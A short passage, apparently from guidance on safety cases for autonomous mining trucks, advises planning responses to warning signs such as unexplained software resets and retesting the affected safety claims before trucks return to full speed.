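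The mine should decide how to respond to each sign before it appears. For example, two unexplained resets on one truck could automatically halve the speed of every truck with the same software. The safety case should state which claim each sign puts in doubt, and the mine should retest that claim before the trucks return to full speed.
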